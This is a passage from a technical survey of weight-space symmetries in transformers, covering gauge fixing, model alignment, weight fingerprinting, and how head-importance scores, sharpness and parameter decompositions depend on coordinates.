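- Ungated GELU and SiLU blocks have none, which fits their lack of continuous symmetries.
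- In a mixture-of-experts layer, where a router chooses which feedforward blocks to use, the sum of the router's weight vectors stays constant.

*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) left open whether the list for multi-head attention was complete. Tran and colleagues gave a proof that it was, but Nguyen and Montúfar then found an unjustified step in it and gave a short proof of their own.

Real training takes finite steps, so the conserved quantities drift. For stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, the expected drift has a theoretical upper bound proportional to the number of steps times the square of the step size. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound. Tran and colleagues observed this scaling in language and vision models. Adam does not follow the gradient directly, so the derivation does not apply to it.

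Weight decay that adds the penalty (μ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) to the loss makes a head's imbalance shrink in proportion to e^(−2μt), where t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Karbevski and Mijoski trained their 124-million-parameter baseline for 60,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006. With these settings, decay alone would reduce the imbalance to about 2 percent of its initial value, although Adam's steps can create new imbalance.

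### How biologists choose a gauge

Researchers who model DNA and protein sequences routinely fix a gauge before interpreting parameters. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* illustrates this with a model of how strongly the bacterial protein CRP binds to DNA. The model's prediction is the sum of a constant and one number for the letter at each position. Adding 1 to the numbers for all four letters at a position and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged.

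In the zero-sum gauge, the four numbers at each position sum to zero and the constant is the average over all sequences. In the wild-type gauge, they measure the effect of mutating a chosen reference sequence. In the maximum gauge, they measure how far each letter falls short of the best one. One position might look like this:

| Gauge | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
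| Wild-type, reference letter G | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

The number for C is 0, 1 or −2, but A always exceeds C by 2. The right gauge depends on the question. According to *Gaugefixer*, a paper on software for this task, biologists often use the zero-sum gauge to describe which sequences a protein prefers, and the wild-type gauge is standard for describing the effects of mutations.

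Many of these gauges are linear, so the difference between two models in the same gauge is also in that gauge, and one can interpret it directly. The balanced and singular-value gauges lack this property because their conditions are quadratic. For example, subtracting or averaging two balanced heads generally gives an unbalanced head.

*Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* also warns against relying on regularisation to fix the gauge. A squared penalty on the parameters during fitting selects a gauge but also changes the model's predictions. Weight decay does the same, whereas changing the gauge after training has no effect on the function.

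### Working only with invariants

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose eliminating coordinates that depend on an arbitrary choice. They adapt a method from gauge theory in physics that rewrites a theory in terms of relations between its fields. For a transformer, they would replace W_Q and W_K by their product, W_V and W_O by theirs, and the token vectors by their Gram matrix, which contains the inner product of every pair and does not change when the residual stream is rotated.

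They sketch an attention layer that works this way. A learned function computes each attention score from two tokens' inner product and their squared lengths, and the layer then averages the token vectors themselves. It has no W_V or W_O, because ordinary learned matrices would make the result depend on the coordinates again. Omitting them severely restricts the layer, and they present it as an illustration rather than a replacement for standard attention. They report no experiments.

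Training the products directly is difficult because a d×d matrix of free parameters can have any rank, so one must either enforce rank k throughout training or accept a different and larger model.

They also describe a version that keeps the vectors. It replaces the matrix X of token vectors, with singular value decomposition UΣV^T, by XV. By the definition used here this is a gauge, since it picks one representative from each orbit by a rule, although they call it "dressing" and distinguish it from gauge fixing. Like the singular-value gauge, it leaves signs and rotations among equal singular values undetermined.

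François and Ravera also propose removing the part of each training step that moves along an orbit. This changes nothing for plain gradient descent, because the gradient is already perpendicular to the orbit in the Euclidean geometry of the weights. It could matter for Adam, whose steps need not be perpendicular. They count only rotations as query-key symmetries, overlooking the stretches that the keys can undo through U^-T. Projecting out only the rotations would leave 2,080 redundant dimensions in a head with k = 64.

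Wang and Wang show that a model can move only perpendicular to its orbits and still return to its original function with different weights, so perpendicular steps do not keep it in one fixed gauge. For a balanced head, the conservation law limits the difference in query and key weights to a rotation or reflection.

A purely relational design may also lose something useful. In the sequence models of Posfai and colleagues, parameters often describe individual letters only if the redundancy is kept, which is a reason not to assume that removing it always makes parameters easier to interpret.

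### Aligning two models

Researchers often test an alignment by averaging the aligned weights. Averaging without alignment can fail, as in the toy network, where the settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both compute 6x but their average, (0, 0), computes zero. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two models exceeds the value expected from the losses at its ends. Two models are linearly connected if this barrier is close to zero.

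The algorithm in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* aligns attention layers in two stages. It first computes a cost for every pair of heads,

‖C_i − C'_j‖² + ‖D_i − D'_j‖²,

where C is a head's QK product with the mean of each row subtracted, and D is its OV product. A standard assignment algorithm then finds the pairing with the lowest total cost. The paper justifies subtracting the row means by noting that the softmax ignores equal shifts of all scores. But the subtracted part shifts all scores equally only if every token vector has the same sum of entries, as after LayerNorm with the gains folded. For RoPE heads the cost also ignores the sine matrices.

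The second stage finds the change of coordinates for each matched pair, by minimising

‖W_Q − W'_Q U‖² + ‖W_K − W'_K U^-T‖²

and a similar expression for values and outputs. It starts from the best rotation and then improves U by gradient descent. With RoPE, the query-key problem splits into k/2 small ones, one for each coordinate pair.

Finding the best rotation is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If B^T A has the singular value decomposition PΣS^T, multiplying B on the right by PS^T brings it as close as possible to A. *ProcrustesGPT* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2025) uses the same solution to rotate a model's weights into a form that compresses better. If both heads are already in the balanced gauge, equivalent heads can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so this step alone aligns them.

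The second stage, the rotation, reduced the loss barrier most in tests on six-layer image and text classifiers. Matching the heads alone left 62 to 91 percent of the barrier measured without alignment, adding the best rotation left 10 to 16 percent, and the full method left 7 to 12 percent. The rotation may have had the largest effect because weight decay had already brought the heads close to balance. These tests were fairly easy, however, because the two models differed only in their first attention layer, which the researchers had reinitialised and retrained while keeping the rest frozen.

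When they reinitialised and retrained whole models, linear connections appeared only on small datasets. They found none for image models on ImageNet or language models on WikiText-103, Enwik8 and the One Billion Word benchmark, despite trying many head orders and random seeds. This doesn't prove that no connection exists, because nobody can certify that an alignment is the best possible one. The procedure they describe also doesn't rotate the residual stream.

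*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* adds that rotation. Its weight-matching method solves one Procrustes problem for all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, matches heads by the products of their weight matrices, and matches neurons by their weights. A second method, learned matching, starts from this result and adjusts the rotation and the pairings to reduce the averaged model's loss on training data. The table gives the loss barriers for small vision transformers on two image datasets and for a six-layer GPT-2-style model.

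| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream coordinates only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching hardly changed the pairing of heads and neurons, and nearly all of its improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. A better way of estimating the rotation from weights alone might therefore close much of the gap. A barrier of 0.41 is still substantial for a language model, since it multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. No one has tested whether the rotation would also connect the larger language models that failed in the other study.

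The same approach can align models of different widths. A rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns can embed a 256-dimensional stream in a 512-dimensional one without changing the function the model computes. For one such pair of vision models, learned matching found a path without a barrier, but only by weighting the average towards the larger model.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

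A company that releases its weights may want to know whether someone else's "new" model is a modified copy. Comparing the stored matrices is unreliable because a copier can reorder or rescale them without affecting the model's output. *REEF* (2024) described weight-based tests as fragile for this reason and because of pruning and heavy fine-tuning. It proposed comparing the models' internal activations instead, using CKA, a similarity score that does not depend on the order of the coordinates.

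Invariants can be compared directly because reordering and rescaling don't change them. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses the singular values of W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O in each layer as a fingerprint. *SELF* (2025) uses the smaller product W_Q^T W_K, which is k×k for a single head. Its eigenvalues are invariant, but its singular values can change with U.

Neither product includes the normalisation gains, so a copier could still alter these spectra unless the test folds the gains first.

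In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a fingerprint from the singular values of W_gate in gated feedforward blocks. W_gate is a good choice because, once the gains are folded in, the known symmetries can only reorder its columns and rotate its input, which leaves its singular values unchanged. W_up would be a worse choice because each of its columns can be rescaled freely. He, Chen and colleagues report that the fingerprint separated related from unrelated models and stayed stable under instruction tuning, quantization and pruning.

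A fingerprint can survive further training and still be easy to remove on purpose. In an ordinary attention head, multiplying W_Q by 3 and dividing W_K by 3 changes the standard deviations of both matrices without changing the model's function. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, nevertheless calls a fingerprint based on the standard deviations of the attention matrices difficult to remove.

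Similar spectra are also weaker evidence of copying than matching weights are, because unrelated models with similar designs and training may have similar spectra. The survey describes two alignment methods. AWM matches the rows or columns of two models before comparing them. MDIR reconstructs the correspondence between their weights and computes a p-value, the probability that a match this close would arise by chance.

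Copies with a different number of layers are harder to compare, because a layer-by-layer fingerprint requires matching the layers first. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, reuses the weights of Mistral-7B but has 48 layers instead of 32. *FNF* (2026) reports that its functional fingerprint detected their common origin and that CKA did not. CKA also gave high similarity scores to clearly unrelated models, so it is a doubtful replacement for comparing weights.

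## Which common measurements depend on the choice of coordinates

Researchers rank attention heads by gradient size, compare models by how sharp their minima are and split weights into components. They can check whether such a result depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored by transforming the weights with a symmetry that has passed the numerical test, repeating the measurement and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Kim turned this check into a standard audit and applied it to gradient-based scores in language and image models.

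Conclusions are worth comparing as well as numbers. If every head's score doubles, the ranking stays the same, but a fixed threshold selects different heads. In some of Kim's tests, the ranking changed a lot with little effect on the pruned model's accuracy.

### Any ranking of heads by gradient norm

If W_Q is multiplied by c and W_K is divided by c, the gradient for W_Q is divided by c and the gradient for W_K is multiplied by c. If their norms were g_Q and g_K, the head's combined score S is given by

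S² = g_Q²/c² + c² g_K².

The smallest possible score is √(2 g_Q g_K), and the score has no upper bound. For example, a head with g_Q = g_K = 1 scores 1.4, and a head with g_Q = g_K = 3 scores 4.2. Setting c = 5 in the first head raises its score to 5.0, above the second head's, although the model still computes the same function.

Kim's theorem extends this to any number of heads. Each head has its own scale c, so if all the gradients are nonzero, one can choose target scores above every head's minimum, assign them to the heads in any order and solve for the scales. Every ranking of the heads is therefore possible without changing the function the model computes. The theorem also covers the units of a SwiGLU block, and it holds under RoPE, which allows this rescaling.

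Kim applied the construction to DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer. The scales ranged from 0.159 to 4.53. No prediction changed, and the largest logit difference was about 0.000008.

### The audits of trained models

The main tests used public text classifiers trained on four tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Each of the 66 audits rescaled either the query-key pairs or the value-output pairs in one layer, using a different scale from 0.125 to 10 for each of the layer's 12 heads. Kim then compared the three highest-scoring heads before and after the rescaling.

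| Score | Median overlap of top three | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1/3 | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of removing the head | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Weight norm times gradient norm | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Gradient norm after balancing | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Two random sets of three heads out of 12 would overlap by a quarter on average, so a median overlap of one third means that little of the original ranking remained. The rescaling also affected gradient clipping, which private training uses to limit the influence of each example. In the median audit, 20.8 percent of examples crossed the clipping threshold.

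Kim also pruned the 15 percent of heads with the lowest scores across a whole model. The largest gap in accuracy came from ELECTRA, a text classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 95.18 percent accuracy. Two equivalent weight settings gave lists of 22 heads to remove, with 18 in common. Removing the heads on the first list left an accuracy of 50.92 percent, close to guessing, while removing those on the second left 94.84 percent. The first list included every head in the last layer, and the second omitted two of them.

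Gradient norms gave the bad list when computed on the stored weights, so they were a poor guide to this model even in its original coordinates. An arbitrary rescaling happened to produce the good list.

The result was the opposite in an image classifier, where the stored coordinates identified the important heads much better than the rescaled coordinates did. Removing the 22 heads that ranked highest in the stored weights reduced accuracy from 98.51 to 15.75 percent, while removing the 22 that ranked highest after rescaling reduced it only to 89.62 percent.

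As a control, Kim measured the gradient of the image classifier's loss with respect to the input pixels, which depends only on the function the classifier computes. The gradient barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99998 for every image.

### Does this matter for ordinary checkpoints?

The theorem covers every setting on an orbit, but training reaches only some of them. In eight public text and image classifiers, Kim found that the norms of each matrix pair could be balanced by multiplying one matrix by a number between 0.837 and 1.077 and dividing the other by the same number. The larger norm was at most 1.19 times the smaller in query-key pairs and at most 1.43 times in value-output pairs. Three epochs of fine-tuning a DistilBERT model left its typical and largest imbalances unchanged to three decimal places.

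These numbers limit the effect of the natural imbalance. Balancing changes a head's score by at most a factor of 1/0.837, or about 1.19, in either direction, so two heads can swap ranks only if their scores are within a factor of about 1.43 of each other. The main audits used scales that differed by a factor of up to 80.

Kim also ran milder tests with scales between ½ and 2, which can reorder heads whose scores differ by up to a factor of four. The average overlap of the top three heads was 0.79 for DistilBERT and between 0.56 and 0.74 for other text classifiers. Pruning heads by their scores in the two settings gave accuracies 17.89 percentage points apart in a model that detects paraphrases, but less than one point apart in a similar model for film reviews.

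Kim concludes that the scale variation already present in ordinary checkpoints is enough to change conclusions. The mild tests don't establish this, because their scales vary much more than the natural ones. The closest evidence, a comparison of stored weights with their balanced version, suggests the opposite. When Kim repeatedly removed the highest-ranked heads from the paraphrase model, accuracy ended at 68.63 percent for both the stored and the balanced weights, compared with 82.11 percent for the rescaled weights. One step of the optimiser AdamW also changed the product W_V W_O in nearly the same direction before and after balancing (cosine similarity 0.995), but not after the test rescaling (0.676).

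For unmodified checkpoints like these, the choice of scale probably reorders only heads with similar scores. However, none of the eight checkpoints was a text-generating model, and Kim measured only the overall norms. W_Q and W_K can have equal norms and still be unbalanced in particular directions.

The risk is greater when an earlier step has already moved the weights along their orbit. Kim points out that some compression methods do this by rescaling or rotating weights before a later step ranks them by gradient. The audits used scales chosen for the test, so they don't show how often this causes problems in practice. Low-rank adapters also call for caution, because training usually starts with one factor at zero and the other random, which is far from balanced. In six trained adapters, rescaling reduced the typical overlap of the 12 highest-scoring rank coordinates to between 0.33 and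 0.42.

### Kim's remedies

The most direct remedy is to remove each head and measure how much the logits change. The result depends only on the head's contribution, but each head requires a separate run of the model.

Multiplying each matrix's norm by its gradient norm takes almost no compute, and the factors c and 1/c cancel. A general matrix U can still change this product, since it can stretch some coordinates more than others. Balancing the norms first has the same limitation if it uses only one scaling factor per pair of matrices.

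Kim's fourth score is unchanged by every invertible U. Write A for W_Q, B for W_K, and ∇_A and ∇_B for the gradients of the loss. With Ψ = A^T ∇_A, the square of the score is

tr((B^T B)^-1 ∇_A^T ∇_A) + tr((A^T A)^-1 ∇_B^T ∇_B) − tr((A^T A)^-1 Ψ (B^T B)^-1 Ψ^T).

This score equals the squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the product AB^T, counting only directions that keep the product's rank at k. In the toy network y = abx, each of the three terms equals the squared derivative of the loss with respect to ab, and so does the total. Computing the score requires inverting only k×k matrices. The score applies when the loss depends on A and B only through their product, as it does for values and outputs but not for queries and keys under RoPE.

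None of these remedies guarantees a good choice of heads. Balancing made the two ELECTRA lists identical, but Kim warns that a shared list can still damage the model.

### Sharp and flat minima

The same problem arose earlier in research on generalisation, meaning how well a network performs on unseen data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little, generalise better than sharp ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that common measures of sharpness depend on the scale of ReLU neurons.

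Rescaling a ReLU layer by α divides the second derivatives with respect to its incoming weights by α² and multiplies those with respect to its outgoing weights by α². At any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, a suitable α can therefore make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, while the network still computes the same function and generalises equally well.

The toy network has the same property. With the loss ½(ab − 6)², the trace of the Hessian at a minimum is a² + b². This is 13 at (2, 3), 37 at (6, 1) and about 3,600 at (60, 0.1). Rescaling can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp, but it cannot reduce the trace below 12, its value at the balanced setting.

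Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness as the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues also proved that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum with nonzero weight matrices, because the region extends along the orbit without end. The learning coefficient avoids this problem because it is local.

These results rule out explaining generalisation by the raw Hessian trace alone, but the minima that training finds may still be flat for a reason connected to generalisation. Dong and Cheng draw a similar distinction for shallow networks, where some flat directions of the loss come from how the weights represent the predictor rather than from the predictor itself.

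### Correcting sharpness for attention

Adaptive sharpness, introduced in 2021, fixes the rescaling problem by letting each weight change in proportion to its own size. In the toy network, if the vector of proportional changes to a and b has length at most ρ, the loss rises by at most about 36ρ² at every setting with ab = 6.

This correction doesn't work for the matrix U in an attention head. Adaptive sharpness never perturbs a weight that is exactly zero, but rotating the query and key coordinates usually makes that weight nonzero, so it can then be perturbed. Rotations can therefore change adaptive sharpness, although they leave the ordinary Hessian trace unchanged. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) suggests that earlier studies found little correlation between sharpness and generalisation in transformers because they ignored the full attention symmetry.

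Their replacement, geodesic sharpness, measures the size of a change (δA, δB) to a head's W_Q and W_K by

tr((A^T A)^-1 δA^T δA) + tr((B^T B)^-1 δB^T δB).

If A becomes AU, then δA becomes δA U, and the factors of U cancel inside the trace. The same happens for B. The method also excludes changes along the orbit. It then follows geodesics, the straightest possible paths under this measure of size, and records the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ. In the toy network, a geodesic multiplies a and b by the same factor, so the result depends only on ab.

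Approximating these paths by straight lines recovers adaptive sharpness under a suitable choice of measure. da Silva and colleagues found that the curved part of the path was crucial for predicting generalisation.

Da Silva and colleagues compared rankings of models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. They report a strong correlation between geodesic sharpness and generalisation in linear networks on synthetic data and in transformers that classify images and text. This supports their explanation for the earlier weak results, although a correlation cannot show that flatness causes good generalisation.

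Another invariant formula weights δA by B^T B and δB by A^T A. Da Silva and colleagues solved both formulas exactly for a linear network that multiplies two weights for each input. With this second formula, sharpness is proportional to the distance between the learned coefficients and the best ones. With the earlier formula, when the network is far enough from the best coefficients, the difference between each learned coefficient and its best value is also multiplied by the size of the learned coefficient. The two formulas can therefore rank the same two networks differently, and symmetry is no basis for choosing between them.

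The method would need a further change to work with RoPE. It excludes all the query-key directions that are free in ordinary attention, but most of these affect the function under RoPE, so the unmodified method would ignore many changes that matter.

### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to explain a network by writing its weights as a sum of simpler parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which each component P_c has the same shape as the full set of weights. The components should add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

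To find the components that matter for an input, they use gradient attributions, which multiply the gradient of each output by the component, entry by entry, and add up the results. For one head, this sum is

tr(∇_Q^T P_Q) + tr(∇_K^T P_K)

where P_Q and P_K are the component's parts of W_Q and W_K, and ∇_Q and ∇_K are the gradients of the output. Now transform the weights and the component together, so that P_Q becomes P_Q U and P_K becomes P_K U^-T. The gradients become ∇_Q U^-T and ∇_K U. The first trace is then

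tr(U^-1 ∇_Q^T P_Q U) = tr(∇_Q^T P_Q),

and the second is unchanged for the same reason. The attribution survives every invertible U, even though the gradient's norm does not, because the component changes in the opposite way to the gradient.

To compute the minimality loss, one of three parts of the training loss, Braun and colleagues add up the most important components for an input, run the model with only those weights, and compare its output with the original model's. The sum is itself a weight setting and transforms like any other, so this loss doesn't change either. They sometimes also match hidden activations, and that term would depend on U if the activations were queries, keys or values.

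The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the stored weights and the sum of the components. It is zero in all coordinates if the sum is exact. Otherwise, multiplying W_Q by 100 and dividing W_K by 100 makes the squared error in W_Q 10,000 times larger and the squared error in W_K 10,000 times smaller. An approximate decomposition will therefore reproduce one matrix much more accurately than the other.

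The simplicity loss has a similar problem. Braun and colleagues want each component's matrices to have low rank, and the rank of P_Q U always equals that of P_Q. But they train with a substitute for rank, the sum of the singular values raised to a power p between 0 and 1, and this sum depends on U. Suppose P_Q and P_K each have one nonzero singular value, equal to 1, and p = ½. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If U multiplies P_Q by 100 and divides P_K by 100, the penalty becomes 10 + 0.1 = 10.1. Rescaling only one head in this way raises the penalty on its components relative to those of other heads, which can change the decomposition that training produces.

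| Part of the method | Any invertible U | Rotations only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | same | same |
| Minimality loss on outputs | same | same |
| Faithfulness loss, if not zero | changes | same |
| Simplicity loss | changes | same |

The importance of a given component is therefore well defined, but the choice of components may not be. Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models, but the problem would not show up in the first one, which computes ReLU(W^T Wx + b) with a single shared matrix W. Because W is shared, the only coordinate changes between W and W^T that cancel are rotations and reflections, which leave every loss in the table unchanged.

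The last column also suggests a remedy for attention heads, which is to put each head into the balanced gauge before the decomposition so that only rotations and reflections remain free. The same check applies to later variants of the method. Restricting every component matrix to rank one would avoid the simplicity problem, because U cannot change the rank, but a squared error on the raw weights would still depend on the coordinates.

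### A table of measurements

The table covers coordinate changes inside a standard attention head without RoPE, and rotations of the whole residual stream. It assumes the normalisation gains are folded into the weights. "Only under rotations" means that an uneven stretch of a head's coordinates can change the result.

| Measurement | Invariant? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| One entry of W_Q, W_K, W_V or W_O | no | also affects pruning by weight size |
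| Norm or singular values of W_Q | only under rotations | use the QK product |
| Rank of W_Q | yes | |
| Cosine similarity of W_Q in two heads or models | no | rotating one of the two changes it |
| Cosine similarity of two heads' QK products in one model | yes | separate models also need aligned streams |
| Singular values and eigenvalues of the QK and OV products | yes | |
| Gradient norm of W_Q | only under rotations | any ranking of heads is possible |
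| Weight norm times gradient norm | only under rotations | also survives multiplying a whole matrix by one number |
| Gradient norm of the product at fixed rank | yes | |
| Gradient with respect to image pixels | yes | |
| Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue | only under rotations | |
| Adaptive sharpness | no | survives rescaling but not rotation |
| Geodesic sharpness | yes | depends on the chosen measure of size |
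| Gradient-times-component attribution | yes | the component must transform with the weights |
| Squared error or simplicity penalty on single matrices | only under rotations | balance the head first |
| Effect of removing a whole head | yes | move value biases into the output bias first |
| Effect of removing one value coordinate | no | depends on the choice of M |

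## Whether only invariant quantities can explain a model

The case for explaining models through invariants rests on two premises:

1. An account of what a network computes should be the same for any two weight settings that carry out the same computation.
2. Weight settings related by a gauge freedom carry out the same computation.

The account therefore cannot contain a claim that is true of one such setting and false of the other. This rules out "this head's W_Q has a norm of 6.2" but allows "this head gives these two tokens a score of 5". Kim draws the strict conclusion that evidence from gradient scores "cannot be trusted" if it changes with the coordinates. Bento compares the situation to physics, where theories often have fewer observables than parameters, and treats W_Q W_K^T as an observable of the head.

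This conclusion restricts what an account may claim, but the account may still mention coordinates. In the toy network y = abx, "b is 6 once a is scaled to 1" is another way of saying that ab = 6. Likewise, a claim about the third column of W_Q in the singular-value gauge is a claim about the product W_Q W_K^T, as long as the singular values are distinct and the claim does not depend on the column's sign.

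An explanation can also use covariant quantities if it keeps them together. François and Ravera would replace the token vectors with their Gram matrix, which describes how tokens relate to each other, but a prediction also depends on how a token's vector lies relative to the columns of W_U. Suppose W_U is the 2×2 identity and the final vector is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in another. The token's Gram matrix is 1 in both, yet the models predict different tokens. The final vector's inner products with the columns of W_U distinguish the two models, and they stay the same when the vector and W_U rotate together.

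### Different algorithms for the same function

One objection is that different algorithms can compute the same function. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count 56 formulas for XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) that use AND, OR and NOT and are at most three levels deep. A bilinear layer can also compute x_1² − x_2² with either two units or one. If "the same computation" meant only "the same function", an explanation of a model could not mention how many units the model uses, or even that it has layers.

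The premises don't have to be read so coarsely, because the gauge freedoms preserve much more than the output. Someone studying the algorithm will find the same attention patterns at both settings of the weights. Each head and neuron also makes the same contribution to the residual stream, apart from a rotation shared by all of them and, for heads, the constant from the value bias.

A more detailed description of the algorithm could still distinguish the settings. In the earlier attention example, one setting computes a score of 5 as 4 + 1 and the other as 21 − 16. If every multiplication counts as a step, these are different algorithms. But the rest of the model receives only the 5, so the difference cannot affect what it does, apart from rounding.

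### What the sum of the heads determines

A coarser description keeps only the sum of a layer's head outputs. For a single token, very different head outputs can have the same sum. Outputs of (3, 0) and (−2, 0) add up to the same vector as (1, 0) and (0, 0), but one head opposes the other only in the first case.

In *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, Cirrincione (2026) argues that no later linear map can recover one head's contribution from the sum of all the heads' contributions. For BERT, a text model with 12 heads of width 64 per layer, Cirrincione counts 704 ambiguous dimensions per token, 64 for each of the other 11 heads.

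This is right for someone who sees only the sum, but usually wrong for someone who also has the weights. Stacking BERT's 12 output matrices gives a 768×768 matrix, which is invertible for generic weights. Multiplying the sum by the inverse of this matrix recovers every head's averaged value vector, and multiplying each of these by that head's W_O gives its contribution. Cirrincione accepts that this map is generically invertible, but maintains that assigning the recovered parts to heads requires fixing a gauge. Computing the contributions doesn't require this, because M cancels when the recovered value vector is multiplied by W_O. The sum cannot in general be recovered from what later layers receive, because it has already been added to the residual stream, and one 768-dimensional vector doesn't determine the two that were added to produce it.

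Cirrincione also tested random matrices M on all 12 heads at once and found relative errors of about 2·10^-15. This confirms the value-output symmetry, but it is not evidence that the heads' contributions can't be recovered, because the symmetry preserves each head's contribution separately.

Knowing the sum for every possible input is much more informative than knowing it for one. For generic weights, these sums determine every head's two products, up to the order of the heads, by the completeness theorem for a single attention layer. Heads that always attend identically are an exception. If two such heads have OV products 3B and −2B, replacing them with 2B and −B leaves the layer's function unchanged.

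The layer computes the same function in both cases, so its function doesn't determine whether the second head opposes the first with strength 2. But deleting the first head would leave −2B in one case and −B in the other. The split between the heads is therefore meaningful if an explanation is meant to predict what happens when someone removes a head.

### Training and rounding

Raw coordinates can also affect how a model changes with further training. The toy settings (a, b) = (2, 3) and (6, 1) both compute 6x. After one step of gradient descent towards 5x, with loss ½(ab − 5)² and a learning rate of 0.01, the first computes about 5.87x and the second about 5.63x. For a pair of matrices, Kim shows that, to first order, rescaling by c multiplies the effect of one factor's update by c² and divides the effect of the other's by c².

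Rounding both weights to whole numbers has similar consequences. It leaves (2, 3) unchanged but turns (60, 0.1) into (60, 0), which computes zero. François and Ravera want to eliminate redundant coordinates, but they acknowledge that these coordinates influence optimisation. The outlier coordinates of the residual stream also carry information about how a model was trained.

A defender of invariants can reply that these examples change what the account is about. A prediction about fine-tuning concerns the weights together with an optimiser, and fewer changes of coordinates preserve that combination. In *Architecture Before the Formula*, Rosario Freytes (2026) likewise argues, more generally, that two models that agree now may behave differently after further training, and that a description is adequate if it keeps whatever determines the quantity one wants to explain.

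The original argument then applies with a smaller group of symmetries. For the queries and keys of a standard head without RoPE, the groups are as follows:

| What the account must predict | Coordinate changes that preserve it | What becomes meaningful besides W_Q W_K^T |
|---|---|---|
| outputs in exact arithmetic | any invertible matrix | nothing |
| outputs after a step of gradient descent | rotations and reflections | norms and singular values of W_Q and W_K |
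| outputs after a step of Adam | reorderings and sign flips | sizes of single weights |
| outputs after rounding to a fixed grid centred on zero | reorderings and sign flips | sizes of single weights |

The norm of W_Q is therefore legitimate evidence about how a head will respond to fine-tuning, but not about which tokens it attends to.

### Invariant quantities that explain nothing

An invariant quantity can still be a poor explanation. Suppose a head does two jobs. It measures how much of a = (1, 0) a token's vector contains and writes that amount of a, and it does the same for b = (0.6, 0.8). Its OV product is a^T a + b^T b, which has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, and the singular vectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), the directions of a + b and a − b. These vectors are the same for every choice of M, but neither corresponds to one of the head's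 jobs.

We cannot identify the jobs from the matrix alone, because other pairs of vectors give the same product. We would have to look at which vectors occur in real text, or at what later layers do with the head's output.

Singular vectors also depend on how one measures length in the residual stream. Halving the first coordinate's unit, which doubles its values, changes the singular values in this example to about 1.76 and 0.36. In the original coordinates, the head's leading input and output directions change from (1, 0.5) to roughly (1, 0.41) and (1, 0.71), respectively.

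In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested how much such choices matter in small image classifiers. The last hidden vector in these networks feeds directly into a linear classifier, so it can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the output if the classifier's weights are multiplied by the inverse. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one such change kept every prediction the same but changed the cosine similarity between two hidden vectors by 0.13 on average. In a network trained on small photographs, the average change was 0.05. In both networks, roughly two of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed.

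In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the remaining freedom consists of rotations, reflections and an overall scale, all of which preserve cosine similarity. Cain's conclusion that hidden representations are defined only up to an invertible matrix is therefore too strong for this case. Ordinary length is still not the only possible measure, and Cain discusses an alternative called whitening, which rescales vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. The covariance matrix used for whitening rotates along with the stream, so singular values computed after whitening are also invariant, though they generally differ from the ordinary ones. Which length is more useful depends on the question, since RMSNorm divides by ordinary length, while whitened length measures how unusual a vector is in the data.

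Méloux and colleagues found that the explanation can remain ambiguous even when the weights are fixed. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then enumerated the explanations that met common standards in interpretability research. Eighty-five subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to a subnetwork's neurons, for a total of 45,543 across all the subnetworks. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches, covering both algorithms, in which changing the activations had exactly the effects expected from the algorithm.

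All these explanations are for a single weight setting, so gauge fixing could not eliminate any of them. The median number of subnetwork explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, though training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. These networks are tiny, and it is unclear how far the result extends to language models. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

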